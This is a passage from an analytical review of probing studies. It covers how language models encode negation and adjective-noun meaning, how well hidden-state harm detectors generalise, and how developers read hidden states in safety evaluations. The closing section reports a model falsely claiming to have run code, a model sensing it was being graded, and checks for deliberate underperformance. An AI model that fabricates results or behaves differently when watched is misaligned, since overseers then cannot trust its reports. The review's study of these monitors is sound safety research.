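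Another of his tests suggests that the combination was weak or missing. A probe trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones the wrong way round in both the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, and the right way round after fine-tuning. In OLMo 2, he copied the fine-tuned model's hidden states into the base model only at the statement's tokens. At layer 12, this alone produced 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represents the negated statement as well as how it answers. In Apertus, the same procedure produced at most 23%, and most of the improvement came from the tokens after the statement.

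## Adjective-noun phrases: what the model encodes and what it answers

Adjectives differ in how they change the meaning of a noun, whereas "not" does much the same thing to every phrase it precedes. A red car is both red and a car. A small elephant is an elephant but not a small animal, and an alleged thief may never have stolen anything. To draw the right conclusions, a model has to account for each adjective's effect on the noun, which sometimes depends on the noun too.

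Dhar and colleagues compared what models encode about adjective-noun phrases with how they answer questions about them. They conclude that models reliably encode compositional information but do not consistently use it to answer correctly. The evidence about answers is weak because many of the models seem to have given the same answer to every question. The evidence about encoding may reflect little more than knowledge of individual adjectives.

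### Three classes of adjective

Linguists often sort adjectives into three classes by the conclusions they allow. Bertolini, Weeds and Weir (2022), in *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment*, wrote the classes down as rules:

| Class | Phrase | The noun itself | A broader noun | The adjective with the broader noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
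| Intersective | red car | a car: yes | a vehicle: yes | a red vehicle: yes |
| Subsective | small elephant | an elephant: yes | an animal: yes | a small animal: no |
| Intensional | fake gun | a gun: no | a weapon: no | a fake weapon: yes |

"No" in this table means only that the conclusion does not follow. Both "former" and "alleged" count as intensional, even though a former senator is not a senator and an alleged criminal may or may not be a criminal. Linguists call adjectives such as "former" and "fake" privative because they typically exclude the thing the noun names.

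The rules are approximate. A small mouse is a small animal, but Bertolini and colleagues mark this inference as "no" because it depends on knowing about mice. "Fake" also behaves differently with different nouns. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) point out in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* that a fake dollar bill is typically not a dollar bill, but a fake watch is typically a watch. People can also reach a privative reading without an adjective like "fake". Hayley Ross's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*, gives the example of a stone lion, which is not a living lion.

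### AddOne, PLANE and COMPCOMB

Dhar and colleagues used three datasets. The first, AddOne, comes from *Most babies are little and most problems are huge* (2016), in which Pavlick and Callison-Burch inserted an adjective into a sentence and asked three people how likely the longer sentence was to be true if the shorter one was. In *add one rte*, a copy of the data on Hugging Face, adding "social" before "class" in "Most people die in the class to which they were born" scored an average of 4.67 out of 5. The same insertion scored only 3 in a sentence about a retired teacher who took over a class. In the test set, scores of 4 or more count as "entailed" and scores of 3 or less as "not entailed".

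The correct answer can therefore depend on the noun and the rest of the sentence. As the title of the 2016 paper suggests, people readily infer "little baby" from "baby", but nobody infers "little control" from "control".

PLANE applies the rules in the table automatically. Bertolini and colleagues took phrases from Wikipedia and found broader nouns in WordNet, so in a typical item the model judges whether a red car is a red vehicle. Some items are much stranger, such as "A democratic security is a safety" and "A private speakers is a articulator", both from Hugging Face's *PLANE Out-of-Distribution Sets*.

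COMPCOMB is a set of 45 word triples that Dhar and colleagues wrote themselves, such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model's task is to identify which of the last two words is closer in meaning to the first. Here the answer is "trenchcoat", because a turncoat is a traitor.

### The two evaluations

Dhar and colleagues tested four families of open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. From each family they took a base model, an instruction-tuned version of it and a larger model. For AddOne and PLANE, they averaged the results of two methods, one in which the model wrote out its choice between two options and one that compared the probabilities it gave each option. For COMPCOMB, they averaged over three prompts.

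| Model | AddOne (weighted F1) | PLANE (weighted F1) | COMPCOMB (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77.97 | 36.70 | 66.67 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 18.01 | 33.73 | 72.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 78.49 | 35.35 | 45.93 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 95.56 |
| CodeLlama 7B, instruction-tuned | 75.36 | 42.67 | 71.11 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 54.92 | 33.33 | 93.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
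| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 20.87 | 34.57 | 73.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.62 | 38.14 | 71.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 29.61 | 33.33 | 73.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.76 | 36.84 | 45.19 |

They then examined every fifth layer of the same models. For AddOne and PLANE, they trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the hidden state. For COMPCOMB, they compared vectors without training a probe, checking whether "coat" was closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat".

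The internal results were consistently above chance, usually peaked in the middle layers for AddOne and PLANE, and changed little with model size or instruction tuning. The models' answers changed a great deal, and on AddOne, instruction tuning lowered the score in all four model families, in one case from 77.97 to 18.01. Dhar and colleagues interpret this contrast as a systematic divergence between what models encode and what they do.

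### What a constant answer scores

The repeated numbers in the table suggest a simpler explanation. Suppose that a share p of the labels is "not entailed" and a model always gives that answer. It finds every item in that class, and a share p of its answers is correct, so its F1 score for the class is 2p/(1 + p). Its score for the other class is zero. Weighted by class size, the total is

weighted F1 = p × 2p/(1 + p).

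PLANE's test sets have equal numbers of both labels, so p = 0.5 and the formula gives 33.33, the exact score of five of the twelve models. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that 85.27% of AddOne's test labels are "not entailed". The formula then gives 78.49, the exact score of three models, two of which also scored 33.33 on PLANE. These eight matches across six models are very hard to explain unless each came from a model giving the same answer to every test item.

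No model reached 50 on PLANE, the score expected from flipping a coin, and none beat the constant answer on AddOne. The apparent harm from instruction tuning may therefore be a change in which answer the model prefers. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B scored 12.62, fairly close to the 3.8 that a model would get by always answering "entailed". Some written answers may also have contained neither option.

The AddOne results may have a further problem, because Dhar and colleagues' description of the task does not match the dataset. In their example, the model has to infer "the runner set a record" from "the runner set a new record". The dataset tests the opposite inference, from the sentence without the adjective to the one with it. Removing an adjective usually keeps a sentence true, but adding one usually does not. If the prompts followed the description but the labels came from the dataset, models would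 have been marked wrong for correct inferences. The paper does not make clear which direction the prompts used.

COMPCOMB doesn't have this problem with constant scores, and most models did better than the 50% expected from guessing. But with only 45 triples, a model that guessed could easily score anywhere from 36% to 64%, and the two weakest models scored about 45%. The set is large enough to show that CodeLlama did well, but differences of a few points between the other models mean little.

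The prompted results for AddOne and PLANE thus provide hardly any evidence about whether these models can interpret adjectives. They show that the models did not do the task as given, perhaps because they misinterpreted the format. PLANE's odd sentences may also have contributed.

### What the probes could have learned

The probes had an advantage over the prompted models because they were fitted to thousands of labelled examples, from which they could learn how often each answer was correct and what kind of sentence to expect. A comparison with chance does not account for this. Flipping a coin scores about 57 on AddOne, and a probe could beat that by a wide margin just by learning to answer "not entailed".

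A baseline that uses only the text would be much harder to beat. Pavlick and Callison-Burch predicted each adjective's most common label in the training data and reached 92% accuracy, when agreement between people was 93%. This rule reflects that adding "brown" usually adds information and adding "entire" usually does not, but it ignores the noun and the rest of the sentence. AddOne's test phrases are new, but their adjectives can also occur in the training data, so a linear probe could learn the same rule.

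A result from Poliak and colleagues seems to point the other way. They trained a classifier that was given only the longer sentence, and on AddOne it did no better than always giving the same answer. But nothing in that sentence marks which adjective was inserted, and a fair baseline for the probe would be given that adjective.

PLANE is better at preventing a probe from succeeding by memorising adjectives. The dataset sizes that Dhar and colleagues report match a version in which no adjective or noun appears in both the training and test data. A probe that succeeds on that version must have learned something that carries over from adjectives such as "fake" to adjectives absent from its training data, but that could still be the adjective's class. The noun never affects the label in PLANE, which depends only on the adjective's class and the form of the question. PLANE therefore cannot show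 that a model has combined an adjective with a particular noun.

A linear probe could show a different kind of combination, between the class of the adjective and the form of the question. Suppose the probe gives points for each and adds them. With "small", the form "is an animal" must score higher than "is a small animal", but with "fake" the order must be reversed. Adding points cannot produce both orders, so a linear probe that got everything right would need a hidden state in which the model had already combined class and form. But adding points can get eight of the nine cells in the table of rules right, failing only on items such as "a fake gun is a fake weapon", so a good but imperfect score is no evidence that the model combined them.

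Bertolini and colleagues trained the whole of BERT on PLANE, and it reached 85% accuracy on unfamiliar words. They attribute part of this success to the way BERT's tokeniser splits words. In their main test sets, the tokeniser split some intersective and intensional adjectives but no subsective ones, so a split was a clue that an adjective was not subsective.

If the probes had learned only which adjectives are unusual, their results would show only that the models' hidden states group adjectives usefully, with "alleged" closer to "supposed" than to "tall". A model could look up this knowledge about words without combining an adjective with a noun. The apparent gap between encoding and behaviour would then be a difference between a trained classifier of adjectives and an untrained response to a prompt.

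COMPCOMB does not depend on a trained probe, but lookup could also explain its internal results. "Trenchcoat" and "turncoat" are both established words, and people write about trenchcoats and coats in similar contexts, so a model that had stored the two words whole would pass.

Dhar and colleagues also did not intervene on the model to test whether the encoded information affects its answers. A researcher could patch the hidden state at "thief" from "the alleged thief" into "the young thief", then check whether the model becomes less likely to answer that the person is a thief.

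### How a model can encode a distinction and answer wrongly

What a model encodes can still really differ from what it answers, and the difference can have a simple cause. For example, a model's score for "yes" might be higher than its score for "no" by 3 when an inference holds and by 1 when it does not. The model then always answers "yes", so it gets 33.33 on balanced labels. A probe trained on the same two scores can classify every case correctly by placing the boundary at a difference of 2. The model's scores distinguish the two cases, but its constant bias toward "yes" hides this in its answers.

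Dhar and colleagues could test for this with the probabilities they already have, either by choosing the boundary on training items or by calculating an AUC, which needs no boundary. If the AUC were high, the answer probabilities would contain the information after all. The negation results give a reason to expect some improvement, because the models' scores usually moved in the right direction even when their answers stayed wrong. If the AUC were near 0.5, the information in the middle layers would have failed to reach the output, which would be a more serious divergence.

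Dhar and colleagues present their result as part of a wider pattern, citing *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), a study of hallucination, as evidence that a model's performance may not match what its internal states encode. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) found that the hidden states of LLaMA models differ between genuine and fabricated answers. Such a difference could help to detect errors, but it does not establish that the model had the right answer available, since an unfamiliar question might also produce unusual hidden states.

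The other work they cite is *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), which trained networks to compute several features of their inputs. Even after a network had learned all the features, some took up much more of its internal representation than others. Which ones did so depended partly on how simple they were, how early the network learned them and how often they appeared in the data. The networks computed the features equally well despite this imbalance, whereas Dhar and colleagues report uneven behaviour even though the representations are stable.

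This finding is a reason to interpret both strong and weak probe results cautiously. An easy feature, such as whether an adjective is intensional, might dominate the hidden states even if the model also computes a harder one, such as whether a fake watch is a watch. The harder feature may also be difficult to find. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation biases* that networks can represent the same nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another. A linear probe could therefore find the feature in one model and miss it in another that uses it equally well.

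### Is a fake reef still a reef?

New phrases are a better test of whether a model takes the noun into account. Ross and colleagues (2024) used 798 phrases made from 12 adjectives and 102 nouns. They asked models questions such as "Is a fake reef still a reef?" and compared the answers with people's, on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". They used C4, a large collection of web text, as a substitute for the models' undisclosed training data, and 180 of the phrases never occur in it.

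In the first experiment, a short context determined whether the thing described was still an instance of the noun. A fake crowd of paid actors is arguably still a crowd, for example, but one made of painted dummies is not. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral did about as well as people. Nearly all the models did as well on phrases missing from C4 as on common ones, so they had probably not memorised the answers. But only six of the 28 phrases were missing from C4, and a detailed context can reveal the answer even to a reader who ignores the phrase.

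The second experiment gave no context, and people often disagreed. The researchers therefore compared the distribution of a model's probabilities over the five answers with the distribution of people's ratings, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Llama 3 70B did best, with an average divergence of 0.17. It was reasonably close to people, with a divergence of at most 0.25, on 75.3% of the phrases. Phrase frequency made no clear difference.

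This result is less impressive given that the best model, Llama, was no closer to people's answers on this measure than a rule based only on the adjective. For the six typically privative adjectives, spreading the probability evenly over all five answers gives a divergence of 0.20, which is better than Llama's 0.26. For the other six, always answering "Definitely yes" gives 0.12, against Llama's 0.08. Applying each rule to its own six adjectives would give an overall average of about 0.16.

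Individual phrases are more informative than the average. Llama 3 70B matched people on both "counterfeit dollar" and "counterfeit watch", although people judge that a counterfeit watch is still a watch but a counterfeit dollar is not a dollar. A rule based on the adjective alone could not match both judgments. The model did badly on "homemade cat", which it called a cat with great confidence, while people's ratings varied widely. It seems to have relied on how "homemade" usually affects a noun's meaning.

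When the researchers had Llama write short stories about a homemade cat before judging it, it wrote about knitted and cardboard cats, and its ratings moved much closer to people's. The model had relevant knowledge that its direct answer did not reflect. This shows the gap between knowledge and answer more clearly than the probes do, because the same model produced both the stories and the answer. Across all the phrases, however, Llama with stories was reasonably close to people on only 61.4%, so writing stories first is not a general remedy.

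A model might also judge a new phrase by analogy. For example, someone who counts counterfeit watches as watches and counterfeit purses as purses might conclude that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, built a program that works this way. It stored people's ratings of 279 common phrases and judged each new phrase by up to five similar ones. On the phrases missing from C4, its best divergence was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B. Its errors explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's, so the two usually failed on different phrases.

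Ross and colleagues conclude that analogy cannot fully explain the judgments and that composition is probably involved. This is plausible, but their program had only 279 phrases to draw on, while Llama was trained on vastly more text. That text might contain a close analogy for "counterfeit scarf" that the program lacked, and the researchers accept that sparse data may explain some of the program's failures. All the language models they tested are also more than two years old. A better test would give current models pairs of new phrases that share an adjective but that people judge in opposite ways. It would also check that the answers cannot be inferred from common phrases with similar nouns.

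## Whether harm detectors read phrases or alarming words

Safety researchers already have pairs of prompts built in a similar way, such as the questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. These pairs can be used to test harm detectors, here meaning probes that classify requests as harmful or harmless from a model's hidden states.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

The Python question comes from XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes how they built it. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, which a model should answer, and 200 unsafe ones, which most models should refuse. The safe prompts come in ten types of 25, including words with two meanings, figurative language, definitions, historical events and questions about the privacy of fictional characters. Each type has unsafe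 counterparts that use the same alarming words. The two types about discrimination share one group of counterparts, and the two about privacy share another. An alarming word alone therefore can't show whether a prompt is safe.

OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, measures how often models refuse harmless requests. One set contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are labeled safe, and another contains 655 prompts labeled toxic. The labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process, so some may be wrong.

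### Probes that learned the phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the most discouraging results in *False Sense of Security*. They tested seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. For each model, they trained a support vector machine, another simple classifier, on the last layer's hidden state at the last token to separate harmful prompts from everyday ones. Accuracy was at least 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same collections.

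On prompts from other collections, accuracy fell by up to 99 percentage points. One probe for Gemma 3 27B scored 99.4% on familiar prompts but 0% on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, so it missed every one. It correctly passed 89.8% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another new collection, so it was labeling nearly everything harmless. A badly placed threshold can cause this even if harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones.

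The training data may explain why the threshold was so far off. The probe was trained on harmful examples from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless ones from Alpaca, which consists largely of commands such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". HarmBench also consists largely of commands, so a probe that had learned to separate questions from commands would do very well on its training collections but miss almost every harmful command. This is a conjecture, and it can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly contains many questions that the probe let through.

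Wang and colleagues suspected that their probes relied on wording. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar prompts, and usually more than 95%. So the wording was nearly enough to identify the harmful prompts, though this doesn't prove the probes relied on it. Probes on the first layer, where a model has hardly begun to combine words, also reached 94% to 98%. High accuracy on these collections of prompts evidently requires little or no information about phrases.

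In a more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb", for example, becomes "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned prompts from two of the collections, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned to treat the phrasing of harmful requests as a sign of harm.

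That is probably right, but some of the cleaned prompts were strange. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacements that sound like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Rephrasing changed the form of such prompts but may also have made them more natural, so the probes could have been responding partly to the strangeness.

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which suggests that they relied on alarming words too.

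When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They infer that the models can recognise harm but the probes don't use this ability. However, they asked about prompts that can be classified almost as accurately from word counts alone. Asking about the cleaned prompts or the safe XSTest prompts would have better tested whether the models had access to the meaning of the phrases.

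### Probes trained on matched prompts

Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself, so alarming words appeared in both classes during training. The probes used the hidden state averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt, in a layer chosen with the training data. Each test used a type of prompt absent from training, together with its unsafe counterparts. The table gives the AUC on these held-out types and on OR-Bench, and the share of OR-Bench prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold.

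| Base model | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |

The best text-only baseline, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUC of only 0.728 on XSTest. The probes beat it on every group of held-out prompts in all four models. This is good evidence that the hidden states encode more than which alarming words occurred.

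The probe's advantage over the baseline is weaker evidence that the hidden states contain the meaning of the phrase. The baseline learned only from the words in a few hundred prompts. If "Python" never occurred in them, the baseline could not link it to computing. The hidden states come from a model trained on far more text, so they contain knowledge about individual words that the baseline lacks. A probe could therefore add a high score for "kill" to a high score for "person" or a low score for "process" and classify both questions correctly, even if the model had never combined the words.

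On OR-Bench, the best text-only baseline reached 0.640, so the probes' margin shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The smallest margin, for Llama, was within statistical uncertainty. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca but 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

### Why the studies disagree

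Training data is the most likely reason one set of probes did so much better on XSTest than the other. A probe learns whatever separates its two classes most easily. If only the harmful examples contain words like "kill", the probe can separate the classes without learning anything about the rest of the phrase.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, provide some support for this explanation. They took 236 everyday instructions and made one or two words in each sound violent or criminal. They trained probes on 2,000 examples per class, including harmless requests that sound harmful. At thresholds where the probes wrongly flagged as many of the altered instructions as the models wrongly refused, the probes caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did. A classifier trained on the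 same examples gained only 3 points when it used sentence embeddings, which are vectors a separate, smaller model produces for whole sentences.

The hidden states therefore provided useful information that the sentence embeddings did not. But at the same threshold, the linear probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of another set of harmless prompts, though the models had refused only 4% of that set. Training on alarming but harmless examples seems to have moved many false alarms to other prompts rather than removing them.

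The choice of layer probably matters less. Wang and colleagues repeated one of their tests on new harmful prompts, using hidden states from the middle layer of three models instead of the last. Accuracy was 32% to 46%, compared with 34% to 43% for the last layer. Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens and did not try other numbers, so the effect of that choice is unknown. "How can I kill a Python process?" has about eight tokens, so the average includes the hidden state at "kill", which is the same as in the question about a person.

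The position of the hidden state can make a large difference. Chat models place a few fixed template tokens between the user's request and the reply. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained separate probes on the last token of the request and the last token of the template in eight chat models. They then tested the probes on requests from new sources:

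| Position | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 27–51% | 1–6% |
| Last token of the template | 97–99% | 47–83% |

Some of this difference must come from the threshold, since the probe on the request flagged fewer prompts of both kinds. But Cao and colleagues also think the state at the end of the template reflects how likely the model is to refuse, because the model starts its answer right after it. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, so a probe that detected an upcoming refusal would often flag them.

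Mishra and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing harmful prompts that other models were equally likely to refuse. Their detector's scores separated the prompts that a model refused from those it answered, with an AUC of 0.76 at the end of the template but only 0.59 at the end of the request. The probe may therefore raise a false alarm about the Python question either because it learned to react to "kill" or because it detected that the model was about to refuse.

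The studies also used different measures. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, which falls sharply when all the scores shift, whereas AUC depends only on the order of the scores. When Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. This result is much closer to the failures Wang and colleagues found than the AUCs suggest. Both studies therefore suggest that a threshold set on one collection may be useless on another.

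### Removing the telltale words

Lee and Kondor tested whether probes still work when individual words are less informative. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and transferred them to a smaller Qwen model without using any labels from it. For comparison, they trained a text-only classifier on weighted counts of words and word pairs. In one test, they removed every text containing any of the 50 words most useful to that classifier. In another, they selected positive and negative examples with similar vocabularies. The table gives the AUCs.

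| Task | Classifier | All test texts | Telltale words removed | Similar vocabularies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Word counts | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| Toxicity | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Sentiment | Word counts | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| Sentiment | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Moderation | Word counts | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| Moderation | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |
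| Jailbreaking | Word counts | 0.982 | – | 0.828 |
| Jailbreaking | Probe | 0.934 | – | 0.778 |

The probes generally did better than word counts, especially on toxicity, but removing the words that the text classifier relied on most was bound to hurt it more than the probes. The test with similar vocabularies is fairer, but some lexical clues remained. Word counts scored at least 0.706, and without those clues they would have scored about 0.5.

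Jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its safety training) is the exception, because removing the 50 words left no jailbreaking examples, so neither AUC could be calculated. Word counts still outperformed the probe when the vocabularies were similar. On this benchmark, a probe could do very well without any information about phrases.

Other benchmarks have the same weakness. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues studied detectors that check texts against written rules, such as limits on how long a company may keep personal data. They found that word counts alone could solve four of seven public benchmarks. On collections left out of training, their probe and a word-count classifier had the same average AUC, 0.728, but the probe was ahead by 0.26 on one collection and behind by 0.32 on another. *ObserverBench* (2026), a set of tests for methods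 that examine models' internals, dropped a safety task because a word-count classifier and a probe could both solve it.

### Scores for individual words

Another way to see what a probe has learned is to apply it at every token. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the output of attention instead of the whole hidden state. They then used the probes to score the words in 300 prompts from another dataset. Some of the highest-scoring words fit the category, such as "culprit" for employment scams. But the weapons probe scored "the" at 0.94 and "terrorism" at only 0.88. "Halifax" and "Fairfield" also scored higher than "terrorism".

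A probe's high score at "the" may reflect an alarming passage before it rather than the word itself, because attention has already brought information from the earlier words to that position. For the same reason, a high score at "attack" could come from the word or from its context. Scoring the same word in several contexts would help to separate the two.

The weapons probe in layer 16 and the data theft probe in layer 19 share nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". These probes are very unlikely to have been detecting two specific kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues had only ten harmful prompts for each category and used ten Alpaca instructions as safe examples. Many of the probes may have learned only how the harmful prompts differ from Alpaca instructions in general. This would also help to explain why their average accuracy fell from 90% on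 held-out data to 65% on prompts from new sources.

### A stricter test of phrase meaning

XSTest prevents a detector from succeeding by reacting to "kill" alone, but a detector could still succeed by adding up what it has learned about each word. A stricter test would use phrases like these:

| | attack | rescue |
|---|---|---|
| encourage | harmful | harmless |
| prevent | harmless | harmful |

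As with negated statements, adding separate scores for the two words can't sort all four phrases correctly, so a linear probe could succeed only if the model had already combined the verb and the noun. The phrases would also have to be new to the model.

Sadhu and colleagues used this kind of design on a larger scale. They crossed two rules with two scenarios so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone determined the answer. All the fast detectors they tested failed, including their own probe and several guard models, which are models trained to classify texts as safe or unsafe. Only a model that reasoned step by step succeeded. This shows that a detector can score well on ordinary benchmarks without combining the parts that determine the answer. The detectors might still handle "prevent a rescue", because combining two words is easier than combining a rule with a scenario.

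### Reusing a detector in a newer model

Developers often release several models built on the same base model, and evaluators would save work if one probe worked on all of them. Tsatsos applied each XSTest probe unchanged to two models built from its base model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned version, and the other was a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on text written by its stronger reasoning model, R1.

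In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

One reason is that a probe uses only the part of a hidden state that lies along its own direction. If the direction separating safe and unsafe prompts rotated away from the probe's by an angle θ and nothing else changed, the probe would keep cos θ of the separation, or 87% at 30 degrees. By this formula, the probes should have kept 82% to 86% in the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes don't use.

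A probe's old threshold may stop working even when its AUC is stable. In the distilled models, the transferred probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming-sounding OR-Bench prompts, compared with 29% to 42% in the base models. An evaluator could reuse the probe but would need new labelled prompts to reset its threshold.

The position a probe reads also affects how well it can be reused after a model is trained further. Cao and colleagues trained the eight chat models further on ordinary, harmless data, producing 138 versions, and applied their probes to these unchanged. The training made many of the models refuse fewer harmful requests. At the end of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version. At the end of the template, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions that had become less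 likely to refuse. These results are for requests from the same sources as the probes' training data. On requests from other sources, the probes at the end of the request kept a median of 84% of their original separation in the versions that refused less, compared with 46% at the end of the template.

### How many flags would be right?

The false-positive rates above are more serious than they may seem, because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose an evaluator runs a probe on 10,000 alarming prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The probe flags 70% of the harmful prompts and 35% of the harmless ones, which is close to the average for the four base models on OR-Bench.

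- harmful prompts flagged: 0.70 × 100 = 70
- harmless prompts flagged: 0.35 × 9,900 = 3,465
- share of flags that are right: 70 / (70 + 3,465) ≈ 2%

If half the prompts were harmful, as in many benchmarks, 67% of the same probe's flags would be correct. The difference comes entirely from the mix of prompts.

With a lower false-positive rate, a much larger share of a detector's flags would be right. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a guard model called Arbiter flagged only 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest. If a detector had that rate and caught 70 of the 100 harmful prompts, about 13% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7%.

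Cao and colleagues trained probes on the last token of the request. These probes had false-positive rates of 1% to 6% on OR-Bench, but they caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests. In this example, they would miss 49 to 73 of the 100 harmful prompts, and between 4% and 34% of the prompts they flagged would be harmful, depending on which false-positive rate goes with which detection rate.

A detector whose flags are usually wrong can still be useful if a flag leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. The probe in the example would reduce the number of prompts to check from 10,000 to 3,535, but 30 of the 100 harmful prompts would go unchecked.

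## What safety evaluators assume when they read hidden states

Safety evaluators read hidden states to detect harmful requests from users, and also to judge the model itself, such as whether it recognised a test, made up a result or was about to cheat. Single words are rarely enough to answer questions about the model. For example, "I ran the simulation" is a false report only if no simulation ran, so a detector needs information about what happened earlier as well as the sentence itself.

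### How developers use internal readings

A system card is a developer's report of the tests it ran on a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. It includes a detailed example of reading the model's hidden states. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn a hidden state into an English description.

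In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built each autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a hidden state h and writes a description. The other receives only that description and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for bringing ĥ close to h, but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative as training went on, and the researchers used other methods to check their findings from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

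For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the autoencoder to a Claude investigator, which looked for hidden states that contained something Mythos 5.1 had not said. In one transcript, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody mentioned grading, but the autoencoder's descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". In another, Mythos 5.1 could not run code, but it compared two game strategies and wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The descriptions at those tokens included "never actually ran it in the session".

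The investigator also found cases in which the model reasoned at length about a harmful action it seemed to have already decided to take. Anthropic concluded that these patterns matched those in earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. For the earlier Mythos 5, however, Anthropic used interpretability to support the conclusion that the model recognised its reckless actions as transgressive.

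Some conclusions in the cards don't depend on hidden states. To check whether Mythos 5.1 was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had a grader model read 800 transcripts and score each one for this behaviour. None scored above 1 out of 10.

OpenAI has used probes for a narrower purpose. A passage from its GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, describes using probes to identify refusals on capability tests and counting those refusals as successes to estimate an upper bound on what the model can do. The passage does not specify the kind of probe. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, refuses 20 and fails 20, the bound should be 80. If the probe misses five refusals, the bound falls to 75 and may be too low. Mistaking a failure for a refusal only makes the bound looser.

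### What answers can hide, and what a reading can add

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest a test, which gives evaluators a good reason to look beyond the model's answers. The paper instead uses linear probes trained on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

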